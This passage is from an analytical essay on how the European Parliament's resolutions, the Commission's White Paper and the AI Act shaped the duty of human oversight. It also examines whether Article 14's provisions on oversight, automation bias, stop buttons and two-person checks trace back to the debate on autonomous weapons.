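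Paet's committee also regretted that the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI had left out military aspects, and asked for a working group on security and defence inside the HLEG. Members wanted the Commission to host such a group, according to the official summary of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The summary lists "human-centric, human-made and human-controlled" technology as the first principle of the law they requested. The AI Act later cited this resolution.

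### One rule for military and civilian AI

The second resolution's title refers to international law, "civil and military uses" of AI and "state authority outside the scope of criminal justice". Its rapporteur was Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the National Rally and of the right-wing Identity and Democracy group.

Lebreton had his own reason for treating these subjects together. In a statement quoted in *European Parliament's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, he described his report as covering "three areas of state sovereignty: military, justice, and health". On this view, a soldier, a judge and a public hospital belong together because they all act for the state. The resolution's general rule on control is broad enough to include banks and private employers as well, although they do not act for the state.

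According to the European Parliament's official summary, that rule requires "meaningful human control" over AI in military and civilian settings alike. A human must at all times have the means to correct, halt or disable it in case of:

- unforeseen behaviour
- accidental intervention
- a cyber-attack
- interference by third parties, or their acquisition of the technology

This is the plainest statement in any of the Parliament's texts that one standard applies to both fields, but it was written largely with weapons in mind. It opens the chapter on military uses in the committee's version, the European Parliament's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021). A nearby paragraph on the risks of military systems lists unintended engagement, cyber-attacks, and third parties interfering with the technology or acquiring it. According to Parltrack, a site that collects the Parliament's records,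 members of the foreign affairs committee had debated a similar list for their own opinion, in which "terrorist groups" might acquire the systems. The danger of a third party acquiring the technology is obvious for an armed drone but rather remote for a program that reads scans.

The committee cited the 2018 weapons resolution, so it knew the phrase in its original setting. The French version has "véritable contrôle humain", which is closer to "genuine human control", so translators may have influenced the choice of "meaningful". The citation and the setting still make a link with the weapons debate very likely.

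The definition requires much less than Article 36's. It calls for the power to stop or correct a system, but not for an understanding of what the system is doing or a human act to start it. In this respect it resembles the EPP's 2018 proposal, which amounted to a veto. A separate paragraph adds that humans must always bear ultimate responsibility for decisions and that it must be possible to identify the person responsible.

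### Soldiers, judges, officials and doctors

In the passages on particular uses, the Parliament asked for more than a power to stop the machine, though not everywhere.

| Use | What the human does | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Chooses the target and decides on lethal action, "exercising meaningful control and judgement" | Use only as a last resort; proportionality and necessity |
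| Courts | Passes judgment and takes every final decision | Reasons for decisions that use evidence from AI; due process |
| Public administration | Does not rely exclusively on what a machine recommends | People know that AI is involved and can see an official |
| Health | Keeps up human contact with patients | Protection of patients' data; equal treatment |

The wording on weapons, as Silicon Republic quoted it, is stricter than the general rule because it requires that a human always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. An officer who only watches a drone and could call it off does not meet this requirement, because the officer has not selected the target. Janes' *No human out of the loop for autonomous weapons* reported that the Parliament's text also called for an international ban on any "human-out-of-the-loop" arrangement.

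The passages on weapons are inconsistent. Members insisted on a ban on "killer robots", yet also held that lethal autonomous weapon systems could be lawful as a last resort under strict human control. In 2018 the Parliament had defined such systems as weapons without meaningful human control. Under that definition, they could not be under strict human control. The January text makes sense only if the term now covered any weapon able to select and attack targets by itself, whether or not a person supervised it.

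A similarly strict rule applies to judges. When the Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report in December 2020, the European Parliament stated in a press release that people must make final court decisions and strictly verify them. Wahl (2021), in *EP Input on AI* for the criminal-law journal eucrim, noted that the resolution dealt extensively with justice in general but did not focus on criminal justice.

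The rule for judges could have arisen without the weapons debate. The committee cited a 2018 Council of Europe charter on AI in judicial systems, which includes the principle "under user control". Due process and the duty to give reasons are also far older than AI or the Geneva talks. Both rules require a human to decide, but they differ on almost everything that makes the decision acceptable. For example, a soldier who selects a target does not owe that person the hearing or written reasons that a judge would.

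For public officials, the committee's main concern was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It warned of "risques manifestes" (obvious risks) when people base decisions only on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations. It also wanted human supervision built into the overall design of AI systems. The warning describes the danger in an office better than the general rule does. When a benefits program suggests rejecting a claim, the harm comes from an official signing the letter without thinking, not from anything the program does that someone needs to halt.

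Some members looked for a civilian rule in Directive 2018/958, an EU law on how states regulate professions. In one amendment listed by Parltrack, members claimed that human responsibility for risky decisions follows from the directive. Another amendment cited it for "supervision and monitoring by a qualified professional". They treated AI rather like an unqualified assistant in a law firm or a surgery, an idea that has nothing to do with weapons.

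Human control is least explicit for doctors. The official summary reports demands about patients' data for diagnostic programs, robot-assisted surgery and intelligent prostheses, and the press release adds that AI should not replace human contact, but neither mentions a doctor's final decision. The Parliament had been more precise in 2017, when it left the final decision in robotic surgery to a human surgeon. The general rule of 2021 does cover doctors, as does Lebreton's statement, in the European Parliament's *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI must remain a tool that assists decisions and never relieves humans of responsibility.

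So the January resolution applies two standards, despite its general rule. It requires that somebody be able to correct or stop any AI, and that a human also decide each case involving lethal force or a court judgment. The resolution does not explain this difference, and it uses the word "meaningful" at both levels. The Parliament's press release after the final vote, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Guidelines for military and non-military use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), blurred the difference further by omitting "meaningful" from its opening statement that AI must be subject to "human control".

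### Why the second vote was so much closer

Of the members who voted for or against, 93 per cent supported the October resolution and 57 per cent the January one. Disagreement about human control probably does not explain the gap, because in October members had already approved a request for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control and a rule that AI should never replace judges. They had also gone further than Lebreton by attaching a draft law.

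The rapporteur is the more obvious difference. García del Blanco belonged to the second-largest group in the Parliament, and Lebreton to a far-right group whose members most other groups tried to keep out of influential posts, a practice known as the cordon sanitaire. The day after the vote, Lebreton announced that the Parliament had definitively adopted "the RN report on artificial intelligence". His announcement came too late to affect the result, but members could easily have guessed before voting that his party would claim the credit.

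The committee stage fits this explanation. Six other groups had appointed shadow rapporteurs, who follow a text on their group's behalf, and the Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report by 16 votes to 4. Six weeks later, the report had lost much of that support. Members may find it easier to back a text they have negotiated in committee than to give its author a public victory.

The content probably also lost the resolution some votes. Members who wanted an outright ban on autonomous weapons could dislike the idea that such weapons might be lawful as a last resort, while those who wanted strong European armies could dislike the call for a ban. On facial recognition, the resolution only asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium, which may have been too little for some members and too much for others. Parltrack lists separate roll-call votes on seven paragraphs and one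 amendment, including a split vote on the paragraph about officials who rely on machines. Members ask for such votes when they want to reject part of a text or put their position on record, so they did disagree about details. But the totals do not show which groups voted against the whole resolution, so the explanation based on Lebreton's party is the most likely one but still an inference.

The general rule is the Parliament's clearest sentence on a single standard, but it carries limited weight because it comes from a non-binding text that 274 members opposed, probably for reasons unrelated to that sentence. The Commission sent its formal response on 9 July 2021, according to the Parliament's procedure file. It had already proposed the AI Act by then.

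### Should one standard cover both?

Paet's committee repeated the EGE's argument from technology, calling AI "in essence, dual use". A drone that inspects power lines can also follow a convoy. If civilian rules are strict and military ones lax, a developer may be able to avoid the strict rules by finding a defence customer first. Police forces and border guards also make it hard to separate civilian rules from military ones, because they are civilian but may use force. The Legal Affairs Committee warned in December 2020 that AI threatened fundamental rights through mass surveillance in both the civil and the military domain.

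These are good reasons to have rules for both military and civilian AI, but weaker reasons to have the same rule for both, since what a person needs to do depends on the use as well as the software. Members who worked on drones recognised this. One amendment, which Parltrack records among those to the committee opinions, proposed "two separate set of international norms for civil and military drone use", although the aircraft may be almost identical.

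Both resolutions appeal to human dignity and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The argument from dignity is harder to dismiss, because a defendant, a patient and a civilian in a war zone have the same worth, and it would be strange if only the first two were entitled to have a person consider their case. But equal dignity has never meant equal procedure. The law of war lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier who has done nothing wrong personally, without warning or a hearing, while a judge who treated a defendant that way would be committing a crime. Even if a person has to make both decisions, each requires that person to consider different reasons and have different information.

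The harms also differ, because a bank can grant a loan it wrongly refused and pay compensation, but nobody can reverse a strike. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous. Halting an attack normally protects the people under it, but switching off a ship's missile defences may kill the crew and, as the Parliament recognised in 2017, switching off a medical implant may kill the patient. A right to halt a machine therefore needs some account of who would be in danger if it were used, which neither resolution gives.

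A single rule for human control may be too crude even for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found the Dutch approach to meaningful human control too permissive, because it places control at the planning stage and may leave a weapon unrestrained after its release, especially among civilians. They found a uniform protocol for every kind of autonomous weapon and every use too restrictive. If a single protocol cannot suit both a defensive gun at sea and a drone searching for targets over a town, it is unlikely to suit a sentencing program as well.

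A shared minimum is easier to defend, under which an identifiable person should be responsible for any machine, understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong, and have the power to act. The general provisions of the January resolution include responsibility and the power to act, but they omit understanding, which Article 36 had put at the head of its list in 2013. A power to halt a machine is of little use to someone who cannot tell when it is going wrong. Above that minimum, legislators would have to decide for each use whether a human must approve every decision, review some of them, or only set limits in advance. Setting limits in advance is plainly enough for a spam filter, but there is a strong case for requiring human approval of every decision to use lethal force, since nobody can correct a mistake later.

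## From White Paper to AI Act: how the oversight duty was drafted, 2020 to 2024

In February 2020, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* suggested making human oversight compulsory, eight months before the Parliament asked the Commission for a law. The suggestion was meant to fill a gap in the rules for products and services. In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations had tested the High-Level Expert Group's questions for companies. Their feedback indicated that existing law already covered some of the group's seven requirements, but that in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

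The White Paper proposed to fill that gap only for high-risk AI. As a rule, a system would count as high-risk if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in a way likely to create significant risks. Software for booking hospital appointments would not normally qualify, because its mistakes would usually do little harm. Recruitment software would always count, whatever the sector, because of how much a job matters to the applicant.

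### Four forms of human oversight

The Commission described four arrangements for human oversight, most with an everyday example, and said there could be others. It did not repeat the expert group's loop terms.

| What people do | The Commission's example | Nearest idea in the weapons debate |
|---|---|---|
| Review and validate each output before it takes effect | Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits | Human in the loop, as Human Rights Watch defined it |
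| Review an output after it has taken effect | A program rejects an application for a credit card | None |
| Monitor the running system, intervene in real time and switch it off | A driverless car has a stop button | Human on the loop |
| Set limits in the design phase | A driverless car stops when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable | Limits on where and how long a weapon runs |

The White Paper's list of forms of human oversight is clearer than the expert group's because each entry specifies when a person acts. Under the group's definition, a human was in the loop if somebody could intervene in each decision. The Commission's example of a benefits office is stricter, since an official must approve each rejection before it takes effect.

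Review after the event has no military counterpart. It probably comes from data protection law, and the Commission added that oversight would not affect people's rights under that law.

The design limits are an odd form of oversight, because a car built to stop in fog will stop whether or not anybody is watching. Article 36 had paired such limits with an operator who understood them and a new decision for each attack. The Commission listed limits as one possible form of oversight without adding either condition. On a generous reading, it expected companies to combine the forms, since it used the driverless car as an example of both the stop button and the design limits.

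The Commission also did not explain how to choose a form of oversight, writing only that the right type and degree would depend on a system's intended use and its possible effects on people and companies. Those criteria probably explain why a benefits claim needs a human decision beforehand and a credit card application does not, since a family may depend on the benefit for food. But a company with a less obvious case, such as a program that sets insurance premiums, could not have worked out from the White Paper which form to use.

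The White Paper excluded military AI in a single sentence on its first page, and the Commission gave no reason. The exclusion applied to the planned rules but not to research. In a footnote, the Commission welcomed the opportunities the future European Defence Fund would offer for work on AI and asked for those projects to be synchronised with the EU's civilian programmes.

### The sources the Commission named in 2021

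The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gave its reasons in an explanatory memorandum and a much longer staff document, the *Impact Assessment* (2021). The *Impact Assessment* sets out five requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, and states that they were "derived from the Ethics Guidelines of the HLEG" after two years of preparation.

The Commission then compared the five with other texts to make sure that EU law would suit its trading partners. It found them largely consistent with the OECD's principles on AI, a Council of Europe recommendation on algorithms and human rights, and an American executive order on AI in federal agencies, none of which is about weapons. In the consultation on the White Paper, 63 per cent of respondents called human oversight very important and another 22 per cent called it important.

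The Commission acknowledged that the Parliament had also asked for human oversight. But it rejected the Parliament's requests for social responsibility and gender equality as too vague for a legal act, along with the expert group's principle of environmental and social well-being. It did not consider human oversight too vague, which is a little surprising after eight years of complaints that nobody could say what human control required.

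The Commission dealt with vagueness by leaving the details to technical experts. The law would set objectives, and committees at the European standards bodies would work out how to meet them. A company that followed the standards could presume that it had met the legal requirement. Moyes had left a similar gap for negotiators in Geneva to fill. The Commission assumed that many of the standards would be ready within three to four years.

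This method comes from EU product safety law, which explains much of the duty's shape. A manufacturer has to show that a lift or a medical device meets certain requirements before selling it, and the Commission applied the same model to AI. Human oversight thus became primarily a property that a provider must build into a system. For systems that threaten people's rights more than their safety, the Commission considered requiring providers to supply documents and information, and leaving more of the risk management to the organisations using the systems. It decided against this because fundamental rights law already bound those organisations, while existing law had gaps in what it required of producers.

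There was no such model in the weapons debate. Campaigners had started with the commander who launches an attack and worked back to the technology, whereas the Commission started with the manufacturer.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) gave the Parliament more credit. The Commission wrote that its proposal protected ethical principles "as specifically requested by the European Parliament" and cited the resolution of October 2020, but did not connect that resolution with human oversight in particular. The impact assessment's history of the Parliament's requests listed the 2017 resolution on robotics, a 2019 resolution on industrial policy and several texts from October 2020. It omitted the 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons and the January 2021 resolution on civil and military AI.

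### What the governments and the Parliament changed

The central sentence of the oversight duty barely changed in the three years between the Commission's proposal and the final text. Under the final text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Most of the argument was about who had to do the overseeing and whether the principle should extend beyond high-risk systems.

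The Council of the European Union, which represents member state governments, published a *Presidency compromise text* (2021) in November and a second *Presidency compromise text* (2022) the following January. The second contained a version of Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight duty. The governments settled their common position on 6 December 2022.

The governments' most useful addition was a requirement that organisations using AI assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The Commission had required these organisations to follow the provider's instructions but otherwise left them free to arrange oversight as they liked. A bank could have bought a system with excellent controls and assigned an untrained temp to oversee it. The addition also brought the law closer to the White Paper, in which the Commission had said that each duty should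 fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk.

The governments also weakened the duty in another provision. The Commission had proposed that at least two people confirm a match by a system that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, before anybody acts on it. Governments secured an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum in cases where the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most harm in these settings, though officers there may also have the least time to find a colleague.

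The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Members wanted overseers to have support as well as authority, and a stop button that halts a system "in a safe state". The final Act includes the safe-state requirement. It also combines the two institutions' ideas about staff, requiring organisations to give overseers competence, training, authority and "the necessary support".

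### From an article to a recital

The Parliament's more ambitious proposal was a new Article 4a with six general principles for all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The first was "human agency and oversight", which was also the heading of the expert group's first requirement. The article defined this as developing and using AI as a tool that serves people, respects dignity and personal autonomy, and functions in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. Everyone covered by the Act would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow the principles.

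Read alone, the first paragraph of Article 4a would have extended human oversight even to spam filters, but members undid most of that in the second paragraph. Providers and users of high-risk systems would satisfy the principles by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. For other systems, standards and voluntary codes of conduct could put the principles into practice without creating new obligations. A regulator would have struggled to fine anybody under Article 4a alone, although a court might have used it to interpret the rest of the law.

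Negotiators for the Parliament, the governments and the Commission reached a deal in December 2023. They dropped the article and moved its contents to recital 27 of the Act, which the European Union (2024) published the following July. The recital lists all seven of the expert group's principles, including accountability, which the Parliament had left out. The legislators call the principles non-binding, but they want them to serve as a basis for codes of conduct and encourage companies and standards bodies to take them into account. The move from an article to a recital weakened the principles, but less than it might seem, because the article had promised so little.

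Recital 27 also contains a small error. It attributes the definition of human agency and oversight to the expert group's 2019 guidelines, but the wording, including "controlled and overseen by humans", comes almost unchanged from the Parliament's text of June 2023. The expert group had explained its requirement differently.

### Why the Act does not cover weapons

The Commission's proposal excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The impact assessment explained that such uses fall under the EU's common foreign and security policy, which has its own part of the EU treaties. For the same reason, it left out autonomous military systems, which the Parliament had included in its list of high-risk uses. The law would still cover products with both military and civilian uses.

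In their position of December 2022, governments added defence and national security to the military exclusion and dropped the word "exclusively". The Parliament kept the Commission's narrower wording. The final Article 2(3) is closer to the governments' version but restores "exclusively". It excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as to armies and intelligence services.

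*Recital 24* gives two reasons for excluding military and defence uses from the AI Act. First, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Second, defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. The text cited here is the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, which still lacks the word "exclusively" in the recital's opening sentence.

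The argument from the treaties is hard to fault, because the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and a rule about how soldiers select targets has little to do with trade. The argument from international law is weaker. The law of war binds soldiers whatever software they use, but it contained no specific rule on human control over autonomous weapons, so the legislators were leaving that question to the Geneva talks.

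The exclusion depends on purpose, not technology. Suppose a company sells farmers an image-recognition program for counting cattle, and an army buys a copy to look for vehicles. The Act does not cover the army's use, whether or not the program is modified. The end of the recital confirms this in the copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. If the company also markets the program to the police, it must meet any requirements that apply to that use. If the army later lends its version to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to the rescue work.

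The law may therefore require human oversight of software in civilian use but not of the same software in military use. The EGE had treated similarities between military and civilian software as a reason to apply one principle to both fields, but the legislators separated the fields even where the software is identical. A provider of recruitment software must make human oversight possible, while EU law requires nothing comparable from the developer of a targeting program unless the developer seeks money from the European Defence Fund or a similar programme.

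Finabel (2026), a Brussels centre that promotes cooperation among European armies, sees room for more EU action. It discusses the Act's "security exception" and argues that the EU could become more competitive and better prepared while reaffirming its commitment to an ethical, legal and humanitarian use of military AI.

A duty that European institutions had discussed in terms partly developed for weapons thus became law in an act from which weapons are absent.

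### Two citation chains back to the weapons resolution

The AI Act's references lead to a text about weapons in two steps. In recital 8, the legislators repeat the Commission's statement that the law protects ethical principles, as the Parliament had requested, and a footnote cites the Parliament's resolution of October 2020. That resolution cites the Parliament's September 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons. A similar chain of references runs through the expert group.

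| Text | What it cites | In what connection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, recital 8 | Parliament's resolution of October 2020 | The request to protect ethical principles |
| Parliament's resolution of October 2020 | Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons of September 2018 | Earlier texts that the Parliament took into account |
| AI Act, recital 27 | Expert group's guidelines of 2019 | Seven non-binding principles |
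| Expert group's guidelines of 2019 | Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons of September 2018 | Concern about autonomous weapons |

These citations show that both intermediate texts were written with knowledge of the weapons resolution, that legislators knew the intermediate texts, and that weapons and civilian AI were not kept entirely apart in Brussels. A member of the Parliament working on the AI Act could easily have come across "meaningful human control" in the documents it cites.

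The two chains of citations do not prove that the oversight duty came from the weapons debate, because neither carries the idea of oversight all the way through. Recital 8 is about ethical principles in general. Recital 27 names human agency and oversight, but the expert group had cited the weapons resolution in a different part of its guidelines. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the Act.

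The dates further weaken the case that the language of human control passed from weapons to the AI Act through the October 2020 resolution. The Commission had already listed human oversight as a possible legal requirement in February 2020 and described four forms it could take, so the resolution cannot have introduced the idea. It may have encouraged the Commission or influenced some of the details. The dates don't count against the expert group as a channel, but the group drew mostly on civilian sources.

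Citation chains of this kind are also unreliable evidence of influence, because they can link the AI Act to works that did not plausibly shape it. The October 2020 resolution also cites the 2017 resolution on robotics, which refers to Frankenstein's monster, so the same reasoning would make Mary Shelley's novel a source for the Act. The robotics resolution is probably the stronger candidate for an ancestor. The briefing *Artificial intelligence act* describes the Parliament's starting position for the negotiations by reference to the 2017 recommendations and the 2020 and 2021 resolutions on AI, and emphasises the requests for laws on ethics and liability.

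The chains are therefore good evidence that the two debates were in contact, but not that one borrowed from the other. Establishing borrowing would require comparing the wording of the oversight duty with that of the weapons texts.

### When high-risk systems must comply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but the oversight duty does not apply yet. Under the original timetable, it would have applied from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and a year later to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

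By late 2025 the standards meant to spell out the oversight duty were behind schedule. In November the Commission proposed amending the Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Companies would not have known the start date in advance. The Parliament and the governments instead adopted the Commission's final deadlines as fixed start dates.

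The official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. High-risk systems must now comply from:

- 2 December 2027, if they are on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or deciding on public benefits
- 2 August 2028, if they are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device

The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on member states that had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. In 2021 the Commission had expected a large set of standards by 2025 at the latest. Its decision to leave the details of oversight to technical committees had made the duty easier to write into law, but it also meant that the duty was delayed when the committees ran late.

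The amendments also move machinery, which can include industrial robots, out of the main part of the Act, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The legislators also softened the general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must help their staff develop their knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have competence and training under a separate rule.

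The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The legislators explained that if one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A company that launches recruitment software for private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the oversight requirement, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

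## Article 14 clause by clause: what can be traced to the weapons debate

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns human oversight. It does not contain the word "meaningful", and "control" appears only once, in "border control". The amendments of July 2026 postponed the oversight duty but did not change its wording, as the consolidated text on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk shows.

Under the first three paragraphs, providers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether people use the system as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible,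 identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

Under the fourth paragraph, the system must enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
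- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Under the fifth paragraph, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match by a remote identification system before the deployer acts on it.

The table gives the closest match for each provision and the best evidence for a link: citation, copied wording, shared authors or mere resemblance.

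| Provision | Weapons debate | European texts on civilian AI | Rival source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective oversight during use | Human on the loop (resemblance) | Expert group's "human agency and oversight" (citation) | Research on supervising automated systems (resemblance) |
| Risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse | No close match | White Paper's focus on significant risks (resemblance) | Machinery law (copied wording) |
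| Measures by provider or deployer | Roff and Moyes on control before and during attacks (resemblance) | White Paper's rule that duties fall on whoever is best placed (resemblance) | Product safety law (citation) |
| Understanding and monitoring | Article 36's demand for information (resemblance) | EGE's "control over and knowledge about" systems (resemblance) | Human-factors research (resemblance) |
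| Automation bias | A "fire" button pressed without understanding (resemblance) | Expert group's questions about over-reliance (resemblance) | Human-factors research (copied wording) |
| Interpreting the output | Roff and Moyes's transparent technology (resemblance) | Expert group's "explicability" (resemblance) | Data protection law on explaining automated decisions (resemblance) |
| Not using the system, or overriding it | Operator's power to override a weapon (resemblance) | Expert group's "human in command" (copied wording) | Right to human intervention in data protection law (resemblance) |
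| Stopping the system | Ending an attack or deactivating a weapon (resemblance) | Expert group's "stop button" (copied wording) | Emergency stops in machinery law (resemblance) |
| Two-person check | Article 36's positive human action for each attack (resemblance) | White Paper's review before an output takes effect (resemblance) | Data protection guidelines on who may review a decision (partly copied wording) |

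Every link to the weapons debate rests on resemblance. The stronger evidence leads to the High-Level Expert Group, to product law and to psychology.

### Oversight during use

Participants in the weapons debate had wanted requirements like those in Article 14's first paragraph for years. The US directive of 2012 required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. iPRAW, a panel of researchers on autonomous weapons, told diplomats in Geneva that human control includes situational understanding and options for intervention, in both the design and the use of a weapon. Article 14 resembles both texts, but it would also be familiar to anyone who had designed a cockpit, so the resemblance does not by itself show that its drafters borrowed from the weapons debate.

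The language of loops also has a civilian engineering history. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines. In one of Sheridan and colleagues' drawings, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the machine, and an extended circuit brings in a person who can monitor or reprogram it. Wilson and colleagues point out that a program that judges loan applications has no such circuit, because its decision does not normally return to the sources of its data.

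*Human oversight and risk-based approach to artificial intelligence* (Kowalczewska, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of Article 14 with the Geneva talks. It examines two proposals on autonomous weapons, one from seven European states in July 2022 and one from a group including the United States, Britain and Poland in May 2023. The seven states wanted predictable weapons, testing, training, limits on time and area, and a human decision on the use of force. The second group asked for interfaces and controls that people can easily understand, and for measures against automation bias and unintended bias.

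Much of this resembles Article 14, but neither proposal can be the source of its core, because the Commission had already published its draft, including the oversight duty and the clause on automation bias, in April 2021. The states could have borrowed from the Commission. Kowalczewska claims only shared ethical ground, not borrowing in either direction, and notes that the military proposals put more weight on commanders while the Act puts more on providers.

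The Act's emphasis on providers comes from product law, and so does some of its wording. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" appears in the EU's 2006 machinery directive, with nearly the same definition as in the AI Act. The directive also requires manufacturers to design out hazards where they can, guard against those that remain, and then warn the user. Article 14 similarly lets a provider build oversight into the system or leave instructions for the deployer. The link to product law is also explicit, since the Act's recitals cite the EU's general framework for product legislation.

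### Understanding the system, and trusting it too much

The clauses on understanding a system and interpreting its output come closest to the substance of meaningful human control. Article 36 wanted the operator to be informed, and the Delft philosophers wanted somebody who understands the system. More recent texts on weapons make similar demands. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, wants the decision to activate a weapon to rest on "sufficient knowledge and understanding of the weapon's functioning in the given circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) warns about weapons whose behaviour can change after activation through machine learning. It says that if users cannot understand, predict or explain the output, they lack control over the effects, and the weapon may be indiscriminate by nature.

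The ICRC concludes that a weapon nobody can understand may be unlawful, which is stricter than the AI Act. Under Article 14, a provider must enable overseers to "properly understand" the "relevant" capacities and limitations of a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Commission's 2021 draft had said "fully understand", but no provider of a large neural network could honestly have promised that.

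None of this wording is distinctive enough to prove a link with weapons. The expert group had wanted AI systems to be explicable, and data protection law already gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. But that right protects the person affected by the decision, while Article 14 requires that the person in charge of the machine be informed, as the NGO Article 36 had wanted. On this point the weapons texts are closer to Article 14 in substance, though no citation or shared phrase connects them with the Act.

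The clause on automation bias has a clearer origin, because psychologists coined the term. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the bias is old and well documented in aviation. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They could not find out why the legislators chose this one over others, such as confirmation bias. The Commission's draft already contained the clause, with hardly any explanation.

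Laux and Ruschemeier found a fuller account in a European Parliament text. Members warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgment, and that keeping a human in the loop is not always a feasible remedy. They called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training", which combines the campaigners' word "meaningful" with the Commission's word "oversight". The final recitals do not repeat the phrase. If it had reached the Act, it would have been good evidence of contact between the two vocabularies.

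Writers on weapons had the same worry. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists ways in which a weapon's controller can fail, including poor training, too little knowledge of the surroundings, and complacency from trusting the machine too much. On complacency it cites two writers on autonomous weapons, Chengeta and Leveringhaus, and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, whose research Laux and Ruschemeier also cite. This suggests that lawyers in both fields read the same studies of pilots and operators, and that neither field needed the other to learn about automation bias. In a later statement to the Geneva talks, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024) also appealed to research when it warned that deference to machines could make human control of weapons "nominal".

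### Overriding and stopping the system

The clause on overriding has the best-documented source in the list, and that source is civilian. The expert group's definition of a human in command includes the clause's phrase "in any particular situation" and its two powers, not using the system and overriding it. The Commission also named the group's guidelines as its source, so there is little doubt about the link.

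Catelijne Muller, explaining "human in command" for the EESC, described a society or a workplace choosing whether to use an AI system. Article 14 gives that choice to the individual overseer, one situation at a time. A nurse may ignore a program's advice about a patient, but the article gives the nursing staff no say in whether the hospital buys the program.

The wording of the stop button clause also traces back to the expert group. Its 2020 checklist asked companies about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and the Act requires "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In 2023 the Parliament added that the system must come to a halt in a safe state. Stopping a machine can itself be dangerous, since a factory press that freezes halfway through its stroke may crush a hand. Machinery law had long dealt with this danger, and the 2006 directive requires most machines to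 have an emergency stop that ends the hazard as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

The weapons debate may have had some influence here through the EGE's statement, but the Parliament's kill switch and the emergency stop are each a more likely source of the wording.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have meanwhile become more sceptical about kill switches. In a statement to the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch (2025) said that a kill switch is only as meaningful as the time the operator has to use it. Peter Asaro, speaking for a committee of academics who want robot arms control, gave states three conditions for every attack: full awareness of the target area, active thought by the commander "with sufficient time for deliberation", and, last, a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Article 14 has a counterpart to the switch and a partial counterpart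 to awareness, but no reference to time.

### The two-person check

The rule on remote identification is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to approve each case before anyone acts on it, and it requires two of them. This is the closest the Act comes to the demand by the campaign group Article 36 that a human start every attack with a positive action, but the resemblance is only in structure. The campaigners had not asked for two people, and checks by a second person are common in banks, laboratories and pharmacies.

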